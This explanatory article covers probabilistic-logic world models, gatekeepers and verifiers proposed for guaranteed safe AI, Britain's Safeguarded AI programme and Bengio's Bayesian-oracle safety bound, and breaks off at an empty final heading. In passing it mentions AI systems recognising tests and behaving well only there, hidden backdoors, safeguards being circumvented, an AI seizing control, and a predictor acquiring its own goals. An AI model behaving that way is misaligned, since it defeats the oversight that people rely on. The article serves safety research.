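# Explicit probabilistic-logic world models as a basis for AI safety guarantees

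## How a probabilistic-logic world model works

A probabilistic-logic world model is a written description of part of the world that combines logical rules, which state what follows from what, with probabilities for uncertain facts. A person can read the description and dispute a line, and a computer can use the same text to calculate how likely a given event is. Models of this kind come from statistical relational learning (SRL), a field that since the 1990s has used logic to build and learn probabilistic models of objects and the relations between them. They matter to AI safety because some researchers propose to let a powerful AI act only after its plan has passed a check against such a model. There is no dispute about how the models work, only about whether they can become large and accurate enough for that job. A site with two pumps illustrates how they work.

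### Two pumps and a power cut

The site lies low and floods if both its pumps are down. Each pump fails on a given day with probability 0.01. A power cut, with probability 0.001, stops both at once. The two failures and the power cut occur independently of one another. ProbLog, which adds probabilities to the logic programming language Prolog, needs seven lines for this:

```
pump(a).
pump(b).
0.01::fails(P) :- pump(P).
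0.001::power_cut.
down(P) :- pump(P), fails(P).
down(P) :- pump(P), power_cut.
flood :- down(a), down(b).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and a number before a double colon is the probability of the fact after it. The capital P is a variable that stands for any pump. The fifth and sixth lines give the two ways a pump can be down: it has failed, or the power is out.

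Before any calculation, the computer replaces each general rule with one copy for every combination of objects the rule applies to, a step called grounding. Here it turns the third line into two facts, `fails(a)` and `fails(b)`, and the two `down` rules into four. Two pumps produce few copies, but the number grows quickly with the number of objects when a rule has several variables. *Tuffy* (Niu, Ré and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a rule for sorting research papers, under which two papers belong to the same category if one cites the other. The rule has three variables (two papers and a category), so with D objects it can have as many as D³ copies, or a billion copies for a thousand objects.

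A possible world assigns true or false to every basic fact. The grounded pump program has three uncertain basic facts, so it has eight possible worlds. A world's probability is the product of one factor per fact, which is the fact's probability if the fact is true in that world and one minus that probability if it is false.

| Power cut | Pump A fails | Pump B fails | Probability | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
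| no | no | no | 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9791199 | no |
| no | yes | no | 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0098901 | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0098901 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000999 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0009801 | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0000099 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0000099 | yes |
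| yes | yes | yes | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 | yes |

The eight probabilities add up to 1. The site floods in five of the worlds, whose probabilities add up to 0.0010999. We can get the same number more quickly by adding the probability that the power goes out to the probability that it stays on and both pumps fail by themselves, which gives 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0010999, or about one day in 900.

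An engineer who has only the pumps' maintenance logs would correctly conclude that each pump is down on about 1.1 per cent of days (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01099). If the engineer then treated the pumps as independent, the estimated flood probability would be 0.01099² ≈ 0.00012, which is about nine times too low. The pumps are not independent because a power cut stops both, and about ten in eleven floods occur during a power cut. On a day when pump A is down, the chance that pump B is also down is 0.0010999 / 0.01099, or about 10 per cent.

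Safety engineers have long used fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of component failures bring a system down. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) observe that reasoning with a fault tree amounts to deduction in probabilistic logic. In their example, two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, so the combined rate is at most 1/n², provided the failures are independent. The failures in the pump room are not independent because they share a cause. An advantage of an explicit model is that the shared cause has its own line, so a reader can check whether it has been included.

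### The safety check

Dalrymple and colleagues' safety proposal has three main components, all present in the pump room example. The ProbLog program is the world model, a mathematical description of what would happen if an AI took a given action. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, in this example a flood probability of at most 0.002 per day. The verifier is the procedure that calculates the flood probability from the program and compares it with that limit. A fourth component, the gatekeeper, passes the AI's commands to the pumps only if the verifier approves them.

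With both pumps in service the risk is 0.0011, which is inside the limit. An AI controller then asks to take pump A out for a day's service. To represent the request, the world model needs one more rule and one more fact:

```
down(P) :- out_for_service(P).
out_for_service(a).
```

Only one row of the table changes. The world where pump B alone fails, which has a probability of 0.0098901, stayed dry before because pump A kept running, but now it floods. This raises the total probability of flooding from 0.0011 to 0.01099, more than five times the limit, so the gatekeeper refuses.

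The verifier could output the table as a certificate, a mathematical object that a small trusted program can check. The checker would recompute eight products, apply the rules in each world, add up the probabilities of the flooded rows and compare the sum with 0.002. This check would not depend on how the controller arrived at its request, so the controller could be a neural network that nobody understands. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement under the name of shielding. It contrasts training that only encourages an AI to comply with a separate layer that checks, repairs or rejects its actions according to a formal specification.

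A wrong model would also have caught the service request, since only B's record matters when A is out of action, but it would miss other unsafe requests. If the controller proposes to move both pumps to a cheaper electricity supply that goes out one day in a hundred, each pump is down with probability 0.0199. An engineer who squares this number, as if the pumps failed independently, gets 0.0004 and approves the move. The correct program gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0101, which is five times the limit. The verifier calculates correctly in both cases. It would also calculate correctly from a wrong power-cut figure. If the real probability were 0.002 rather than 0.001, the site would break its specification even with both pumps in service, and no calculation inside the program could reveal this.

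### The distribution semantics

The method behind the table is general. Sato (1995), in *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics*, split a logic program into facts and rules and put a probability distribution on the facts alone. Each way of fixing the facts leaves an ordinary logic program. If its rules don't use negation, that program has exactly one least model, in which everything that follows from the facts and rules is true and everything else is false. The distribution over facts therefore determines a single distribution over complete worlds. Sato called this distribution semantics.

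For a finite program the definition comes down to two formulas, which De Raedt and Kimmig (2013), in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, set out as follows. Let F be the set of basic facts, let fact i have probability pᵢ, and let F′ be the facts that are true in some world. Then

P(F′) = ∏ pᵢ (over facts in F′) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (over facts not in F′)

P(query) = Σ P(F′), over every F′ from which the rules derive the query.

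The first formula gives the probability column of the table, and the second adds up that column over the rows with a flood. A conditional probability, such as that of a power cut given a flood, is the probability of both divided by the probability of the evidence, here the flood. With n basic facts there are 2ⁿ worlds, so software for large programs has to avoid going through them one at a time.

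Sato did not require the basic facts to be independent. In a small example from the paper, two facts have probabilities 0.4 and 0.5, but both are true with probability 0.1, whereas independence would make it 0.2. De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen (2007), in *ProbLog*, did require independence. Each clause of a ProbLog program has its own probability of belonging to a randomly sampled program, independently of the others, and the answer to a query is the probability that the query succeeds in such a sample. De Raedt and colleagues tried the language on discovering links in biological networks.

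Despite this requirement, ProbLog can describe worlds where events depend on each other, because independent basic choices can produce dependent consequences through shared causes. Marra and colleagues count the belief that it can't among the common misconceptions about the field. In the pump program, `fails(a)`, `fails(b)` and `power_cut` are independent, but `down(a)` and `down(b)` are not, since one pump being down makes it about nine times likelier that the other is down too. A program must, however, include a cause for every dependence. If two pumps tend to break in the same week and nobody knows why, the program still needs a named common cause, even if the name is only `bad_week`.

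Logic programs also follow the closed-world assumption, under which anything that does not follow from the program is false. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a single rule, "a if b". In ordinary logic, this rule permits three worlds: neither is true, only a is true, or both are true. As a logic program, it permits only the world in which both are false, because nothing makes b true and nothing else makes a true. In the pump room, a pump is therefore down only if something in the program causes it to be. The program has no line for a blocked inlet, so inlets never block in this model.

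### Markov logic

The other main design in SRL starts from the opposite end. Ordinary logical formulas are hard constraints: a world that violates one is impossible. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, softened them. Their Markov logic network (MLN) is a list of formulas, each with a numerical weight, and a world that violates a formula becomes less probable without becoming impossible. The probability of a world x is

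P(x) = exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x)) / Z

where wᵢ is the weight of formula i, nᵢ(x) is the number of its grounded copies that are true in x, and Z is the sum of the exponential term over all worlds, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. One of their examples is the formula "smoking causes cancer", with weight 1.5. As a universal statement it is false, since plenty of smokers never get cancer. As a weighted formula it means that each additional smoker without cancer makes a world e^1.5, or about 4.5, times less probable, other things being equal.

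The pump room can also be written in this form. The formula `fails(p)` has weight ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6, and `power_cut` has weight ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −6.9. Two hard formulas require that a pump is down if and only if it has failed or the power is out, and that the site floods if and only if both pumps are down. Markov logic does not distinguish basic from derived facts, so there are six atoms and 64 worlds. The hard formulas rule out all but the eight in the table. For the world where both pumps fail and the power stays on, the sum in the exponent is about −9.2 and Z is about 1.0213, so the probability is 0.0000999, as before. The "only if" halves of the hard formulas are essential because Markov logic does not make the closed-world assumption. Without them, a pump could be down even if it had not failed and the power was on.

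In this translation the weights are easy to interpret because each is the logarithm of the odds of one independent fact, but this is no longer true once soft formulas link several objects. For example, a network might have only two formulas, `power_cut` with some negative weight and "if there is a power cut, pump p is down" with weight 3. The second formula is true of every pump whenever there is no power cut, so each extra pump multiplies the odds of a power cut by about 0.52. A site with ten pumps would appear to have a far more reliable electricity supply than a site with two. Russell (2015), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, identifies this as a semantic difficulty of Markov logic: weights that fit one number of objects do not carry over to another, and irrelevant objects can shift an answer to an arbitrary extent. For someone who reads a model to decide whether to trust it, a ProbLog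 probability is much easier to check because it can be compared with a maintenance log.

### How logic and probability came together

First-order logic and probability theory each had something the other lacked. First-order logic, the logic of objects, relations and words like "every" and "some", is concise. Russell estimates that the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic and about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, which has no variables and so needs a separate symbol for every piece on every square at every move. But first-order logic cannot express that something is merely likely, and every conclusion follows from a single contradiction in a knowledge base.

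Mathematicians first tried to fix this by attaching probabilities directly to logical sentences, an idea that goes back to Leibniz and Boole and that Haim Gaifman and Nils Nilsson made precise in the twentieth century. But according to Russell, each such sentence only narrows down the possible distributions, and it is hard to write a set of sentences that leaves exactly one. In the pump example, if we know only that each pump is down with probability 0.011, the probability of a flood could be anything from zero to 0.011.

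Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, solved that problem. A network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a small table of probabilities at each variable, and every well-formed network defines exactly one distribution. Pearl's standard example is a house alarm that either a burglary or an earthquake can set off. Because a Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, modelling a whole neighbourhood requires separate alarm and burglary variables for every house, with the same tables copied each time. At first researchers wrote ordinary program loops to generate the copies. Then they began to write the repeated pattern as a logical rule with variables and let the computer ground it by substituting each house into the rule.

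Richardson and Domingos trace combinations of probability and logic back to 1992 and list early work by David Poole, Stephen Muggleton and Sato. Most of these combinations joined probability to a restricted part of first-order logic, such as the if-then rules of Prolog, or to the language of databases. Learning was a large part of the appeal, because much of the world's data is in tables about things and their connections, such as papers and their authors, or proteins and the proteins they bind to. De Raedt and Kersting (2010) identify two main streams in later work. In the first, typified by Markov logic, the computer uses the logic as a template to build a large graphical model. In the second, which includes ProbLog, the logic is a program and the randomness is in its facts.

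Twenty years after Sato's paper, researchers still disagreed about how far the logical and probabilistic traditions had merged. Russell, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ended the 2015 survey by saying that "these are early days in the process of unifying logic and probability". Domingos, Kersting and colleagues wrote to the journal to object. They pointed to Markov logic, probabilistic logic programming and faster inference methods, and said the field was "well on our way to solving this longstanding problem".

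## The case for world models that people can audit

In 2024, Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and Russell, proposed basing the safety of powerful AI on explicit models of the world. They call this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Their argument begins with the limits of testing, which is how AI companies mostly judge their models now.

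### What testing leaves open

Testers ask a model many questions and count the unsafe answers, or they try to provoke it into misbehaving, which is called red-teaming. They learn something definite if they find a fault, but much less if they find none. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation and that users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

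Testing can estimate a failure rate as long as conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is weak evidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. In the pump room, confirming the limit of 0.002 floods per day with the same confidence takes about 1,500 days, or four years, without a flood. Confirming a limit of one in a million per day would take about eight thousand years.

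Bounds estimated from tests also stop holding when conditions change. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect bigger changes with advanced AI. Attackers will look for inputs that the testers missed, a deceptive system may recognise a test and behave well only there, and the AI's own actions will create situations that nobody has tested. Better tests and a better theory of neural networks could tighten the bounds, but they would still hold only if deployment resembles the tests.

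They cite bridges as a precedent for doing better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of civil engineering later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better materials presumably helped too, but engineers can now calculate how much load a bridge will bear before anyone crosses it.

### Outcomes and outputs

A proof about software normally relates a program's inputs to its outputs. A verifier could prove, without a world model, that the pump room's controller never orders both pumps out of service at once. But the controller could obey this rule and still move both pumps to the cheaper electricity supply, which would flood the site one day in a hundred. To work out which commands lead to a flood, the verifier needs a model that connects electricity, pumps and water. Dalrymple (2024) similarly argues in *Safeguarded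 AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, that rules about inputs and outputs can define a program's robustness to hostile inputs, but not any physical kind of safety.

The same problem arises with a chatbot, since whether its advice harms someone can depend on many facts about that person's life. A developer could avoid modelling those facts by requiring that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs from its neural network. Outcomes are also sometimes easier to define. It is hard to specify formally what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, but much easier to specify that the car as a whole must not hit anyone.

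### Why the model should be readable

A guarantee about outcomes is only as good as the model behind it, so someone who knows the site has to be able to read the program and notice if the power cut is missing. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, which would be the "root of trust" for everything certified against them. Dalrymple and colleagues add the political reason that regulators and the public can challenge assumptions that a developer has to write down. Countries that distrust each other could also check one another's certificates, much as the parties to nuclear treaties verify compliance.

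An alternative is to make the AI itself readable and prove things about it directly. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this option but expect the world model to be simpler in many cases, as the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They concede that which is simpler will depend on the domain. Chess is a favourable example because its rules are exact and complete, and nobody has such rules for a hospital or an economy.

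The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every other safety strategy also relies on assumptions about the world, and that a verifier can allow for errors in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for a thousand steps but only 37 per cent for ten thousand, so long plans need extremely accurate models. An operator can reduce the problem by approving the AI for a short period, after which it must be verified again or a backup system takes over.

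They also argue that an AI able to seize control would need a sufficiently accurate world model to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, such models must be too. This is a good argument that accurate models can exist, but it does not show that people could read them, because the AI's own model might be a neural network.

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. But if an operator might forget to switch pump A back on, the gatekeeper has to refuse the plan, because the flood risk in that case is 0.011. The model stays readable, but the system becomes more cautious and so less useful.

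### From black-box simulators to physics

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if someone managed to build it. The examples in the right-hand column apply their levels to the pump room.

| Level | World model | Pump-room example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A controller trained on old operating records |
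| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the water level |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A network that proposes many possible pump programs and gives the engineers' own program a reasonable probability |
| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-generated, that experts have fully audited | The seven-line program, after engineers have checked every line |
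| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A pump model derived from mechanics and electromagnetism |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the controller never orders both pumps off at once |

A black-box simulator (level 1) may predict very well, but its assumptions are spread over a huge number of numerical weights. We can only find out whether it leaves out power cuts by testing it, which brings back all the problems of testing. Many machine-learning methods also make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations unlike their training data. In an audited causal model (level 3), an expert knows where to look for each assumption about what causes what. But the expert may read all seven lines and not think of a blocked inlet.

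At level 4, a proof replaces the expert's judgement. A model is a sound abstraction if, roughly, it allows everything that physics allows the real system to do. Any limit proved in the model then holds for the real system, even if the model is crude. The computation would be immense, so Dalrymple and colleagues would build such models in layers, much as scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Even a perfect theory of physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which people have to learn from observation.

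Level 5 gives the strongest guarantee, but few specifications can be guaranteed at that level. For example, no limit on flooding could be guaranteed, because in some possible world the site floods whatever the pumps do. A single system can mix levels, with rigorous models of its sensors and less rigorous models of the people around it. Dalrymple aimed the British programme at levels 2 to 4.

Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly sophisticated tests, up to automated tools that monitor the AI's internal states while searching for inputs that make it fail. A verifier at level 6 or 7 would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, users also know how much it has left uncovered when it stops. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure under the world model, and at level 10 the proof is short enough for people to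 read.

Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The table of eight worlds for the pump room reaches level 10. The British programme also accepted level 7, which combines a search for the worst case with estimates that become correct only in the limit. When a gatekeeper has to decide, these estimates come with no bound on their error.

### Proofs down to the hardware

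Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another of the seventeen co-authors, had already made a more radical case in *Provably safe systems* (2023), subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, the plan starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their chips. Sensors, memory devices and processors would each come with a physics-based proof that they meet their specification and that tampering will be detectable. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems and prove those safe too. Where possible, they would replace neural networks with ordinary code, either written by an AI or extracted from a trained network by a tool.

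People would not need to understand the resulting code or its proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check even a proof that only an AI could find. They would still need to understand the specification and the physical assumptions. Some applications could come early, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Russell has argued for building AI out of components with clear semantics, meaning that each component can be read as a definite claim about the world. The line `0.001::power_cut` can be read as the claim that a power cut has probability 0.001, whereas a single weight in a neural network has no such reading. Markov logic falls between the two, because the meaning of its weights depends on the number of objects.

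Clear claims matter most when engineers combine components. A proof about a large system is easier to find if it can be split into proofs about the parts, but then someone has to state what each part guarantees to the others. Many learned components lack such a statement. Sanjit Seshia, also a co-author, has worked with colleagues on ways to infer one automatically.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

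The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million behind these ideas. It compared the guarantees it wanted with the safety standards of nuclear power and passenger aviation, as The Next Web reported in *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, asked for a guarantee of this form:

P(unsafe course of events, given C) ≤ p, for every C in I

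Here C is one set of initial conditions where the AI will operate, I is the infinite family of all plausible ones, and p is the risk that people have agreed to accept. An ordinary evaluation estimates how often a model gives unsafe answers to a finite list of questions. The limit in the formula must hold under every plausible condition, including those nobody has tried. Suppose the pump engineers know only that the daily probability of a power cut is between 0.0005 and 0.0015. The worst case gives a flood risk of 0.0016, which is within the limit of 0.002. If the probability could be as high as 0.002, the worst case is 0.0021, so the site exceeds the limit and fails, even if 0.001 is the most likely figure.

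General-purpose AI would do most of the work, by helping experts write the models and specifications, searching for proofs, and training controllers that are easy to verify. Dalrymple listed ProbLog among the existing modelling languages that a new common language should unify.

Through the programme, Dalrymple also hoped to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In a simple game-theoretic model, he assumed that decision-makers expected this route to take 30 years and to yield 3 per cent of the profit from unconstrained AI. A successful demonstration might change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, which would make cooperation a rational choice for each player.

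ARIA planned to award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for machine-learning work, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Nine other teams received money to prepare applications, and Oxford researchers led two of them (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so the abilities the programme had meant to fund would probably soon arrive "by default". ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no winner anyway. It said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged.

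ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications in physical operations, such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director and rewrote its thesis in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, confirms that the £18 million went into tools for formal modelling and proof. It also sets aside the political aim for now, because timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely". The programme would instead make society more resilient, beginning with software that attackers cannot break.

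Since then the agency has chosen eight cybersecurity projects to share £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further funding call takes applications on a rolling basis and offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice.

### Timing, politics and the untested part

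The machine-learning award ended because of timing, and later events support the decision. Proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann recalls that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. The programme had bet that AI would greatly reduce the work of formal proof, and for software this is happening without the specialised models it had planned to fund.

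Success with software is much weaker evidence about world models. The "world" of a program consists largely of the computer it runs on, the inputs it may receive and what an attacker can do. Engineers designed the computer to follow a written description, and nobody has to estimate how often the power fails. Ammann warns in the same letter that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system remains hard. The cancelled round of applications was the main planned field test of whether audited models could support guarantees for physical operations, and its cancellation leaves that question open.

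The loss of confidence in a consensus is more serious, though it affects what gatekeepers could achieve rather than whether anyone can build them. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it. When ARIA dropped the physical applications, it said the pace of progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Once anyone can obtain a powerful model with no gatekeeper, even a perfect world model at one power company would not stop an attacker elsewhere, so it makes sense to spend money on hardening the company's software.

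Work on world models continues on a smaller scale. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists several theory projects as active, including one on stochastic modelling and verification and "Event Structures as World Models". One of the original application teams has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. Ammann still wants to move from software to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But the programme ends in late 2027, and she leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

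## The case for a learned predictor that keeps its uncertainty

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has developed a version of the proposal that doesn't require anyone to read a whole world model. A neural network learns how probable different theories of the world are, and a gatekeeper blocks any action that would be too dangerous if one of the plausible theories were true. Each theory still has an explicit probability, but most of the knowledge is in the network's weights.

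### Many theories instead of one

An ordinary neural network learns a single explanation of its training data. Other explanations may fit the data equally well but lead to different predictions in a new situation, so the network can be confidently wrong there. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio proposed keeping every explanation that fits the data.

Here a theory is a computer program, such as the seven-line pump program. Before any data come in, a program that takes L bits to write down gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, called its prior, so simpler theories get more weight. Each observation multiplies a theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives each theory's posterior. The gatekeeper rejects an action if any theory with a substantial posterior predicts serious harm. It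 will therefore reject any action that the true theory predicts will cause serious harm, as long as the true theory has a substantial posterior.

No computer can go through all possible programs, so Bengio would train a neural network to estimate the probabilities that the gatekeeper needs. A larger network or longer training would improve the estimates without any new data. The network will still make mistakes. If it rates a false theory that predicts disaster as plausible, the gatekeeper will only be too cautious. Missing a plausible theory altogether is the serious error, and it is hard to detect because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never produce it for checking.

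As a partial remedy, Bengio proposed having the network consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that people have also missed. He also wanted the theories to be translatable into natural language as far as possible, but accepted that people might understand a theory's concepts without being able to put all its relationships into words. Reading the theories would help people catch mistakes, but the safety argument would depend on the probabilities.

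### A bound on the true risk

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a theorem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee's highest risk estimate is always at least as high as the right member's, whereas a majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. The theorem uses the highest estimate among members whose theories the data have not made implausible.

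Suppose the pump engineers have three theories about how often the power fails, and then observe 300 days without a power cut.

| Daily probability of a power cut | Prior | Posterior after 300 days | Flood risk per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.724 | 0.0011 |
| 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.268 | 0.0021 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.0101 |

The posterior-weighted average flood risk is 0.0014, which is below the limit of 0.002, even though the risk exceeds the limit under two of the three theories. A cautious gatekeeper would instead use the highest risk among the plausible theories, so it needs a rule for which theories count as plausible.

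The rule depends on a number α between 0 and 1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of itself and all the theories above it. With α = 0.3, only the top theory qualifies, and the gatekeeper approves normal operation. With α = 0.1, the middle theory also qualifies, because its posterior of 0.268 is 27 per cent of the top two theories' total of 0.992, and the gatekeeper refuses. The bottom theory qualifies only if α is 0.008 or less.

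To guarantee that the true theory, i*, stays in the plausible set, we need to know how far bad luck can push its posterior down. The proof looks at the inverse of that posterior. Let P(j) be the current probability of theory j and Pⱼ(z) the probability that theory j gives to the next observation z. The true theory generates z, so the expected value of the inverse after the observation is

Σ_z Pᵢ*(z) × [Σⱼ P(j)Pⱼ(z)] / [P(i*)Pᵢ*(z)] ≤ 1 / P(i*)

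The factor Pᵢ*(z) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most 1. The inverse of the true theory's posterior therefore does not grow on average, however the data depend on one another. A quantity that is never negative and does not grow on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. (If the chance were higher, an investor could expect to profit from a share whose price behaved this way by buying it and selling when it reached that level.) So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

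Any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the plausible set, because the total it is compared with cannot exceed 1. If α < δP(i*), where P(i*) now means the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at all times. Whenever it is in the set, the highest risk in the set is at least as high as the true risk.

To have 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05) whichever of the three theories is true, the engineers need α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. All three theories are then plausible, and the bound on the flood risk is 0.0101. More data will shrink the set of plausible theories, but slowly when the hazard is rare. With α = 0.004, about 80 more days without a power cut would remove the bottom theory. If the top theory is true, removing the middle one would typically take around 40 years, and the gatekeeper would refuse normal operation until then.

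### What the bound assumes

The theorem requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero, and otherwise more data may not help. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an observer who considers only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. As tosses accumulate, the observer becomes almost certain of one theory, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. In the pump room, if every theory leaves out blocked inlets, the most cautious theory leaves them out too.

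Letting the theories be arbitrary programs makes it more likely that a true one is included, but gives that theory a tiny prior. The pump program has about 150 characters, or 1,200 bits as plain text, so its weight under Bengio's 2024 prior would be about 10⁻³⁶¹. A guarantee that covers the pump program would need an even smaller α, and a rival theory would then stay plausible until the data had almost completely ruled it out. A compact encoding would help, but a theory of a hospital or an economy would be far longer than the pump program's seven lines.

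An experiment in the same paper shows how strongly the results depend on α. An agent chooses among ten slot-machine arms at each of up to 25 steps. Each arm has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally probable at the start. The machine explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a threshold, so the arms that pay best are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each type of gatekeeper.

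When α was close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the gatekeeper rarely rejected anything. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a gatekeeper that averaged the risk over all theories. Since each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives 95 per cent confidence only for α below about 0.00005, where the gatekeeper blocks nearly everything. For larger α, the gatekeeper underestimated risk less often than the theorem allows, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50 per cent.

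The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is how to limit this excess caution. One possible remedy is a human mentor who shows the agent which actions are harmless. They also leave open how to estimate the posterior efficiently, how to find the most cautious plausible theory in time to act, and how to turn a natural-language description of harm into something with a probability. A complete theory of the data would usually be too large to handle, so they want a bound that needs only partial explanations. A neural network's estimates will also contain errors, which the agent might learn to exploit.

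### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montréal, to build such a system, called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different danger from the 2024 theorem, namely that the predicting network might acquire its own goals and slant its answers to serve them.

LawZero's first measure is to rewrite the training data. Most text records what someone chose to say, so a network that learns to continue text also learns to imitate people's aims. LawZero would turn each source into a contextualised statement, such as "the maintenance log of 3 May lists the inlet as clear", which can be true even if the inlet is blocked. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements may appear as plain facts. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist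 AI* that if someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a network trained on contextualised statements would mainly learn more about the people who make the claim.

A component called the Explainer then proposes statements that could account for each record. If the record reports a claim, the claim itself must be one of them. For the maintenance log, the Explainer must propose "the inlet is clear" and might add "the technician skipped the inspection". The Predictor, a neural network, gives each statement a probability. Users can later ask whether the inlet is clear, rather than what a technician would say about it.

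Under the second measure, developers may train the Predictor by rewarding it for matching the posterior on a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well they did in use. LawZero would start from a randomly initialised network rather than an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people.

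### The 2026 safety bound

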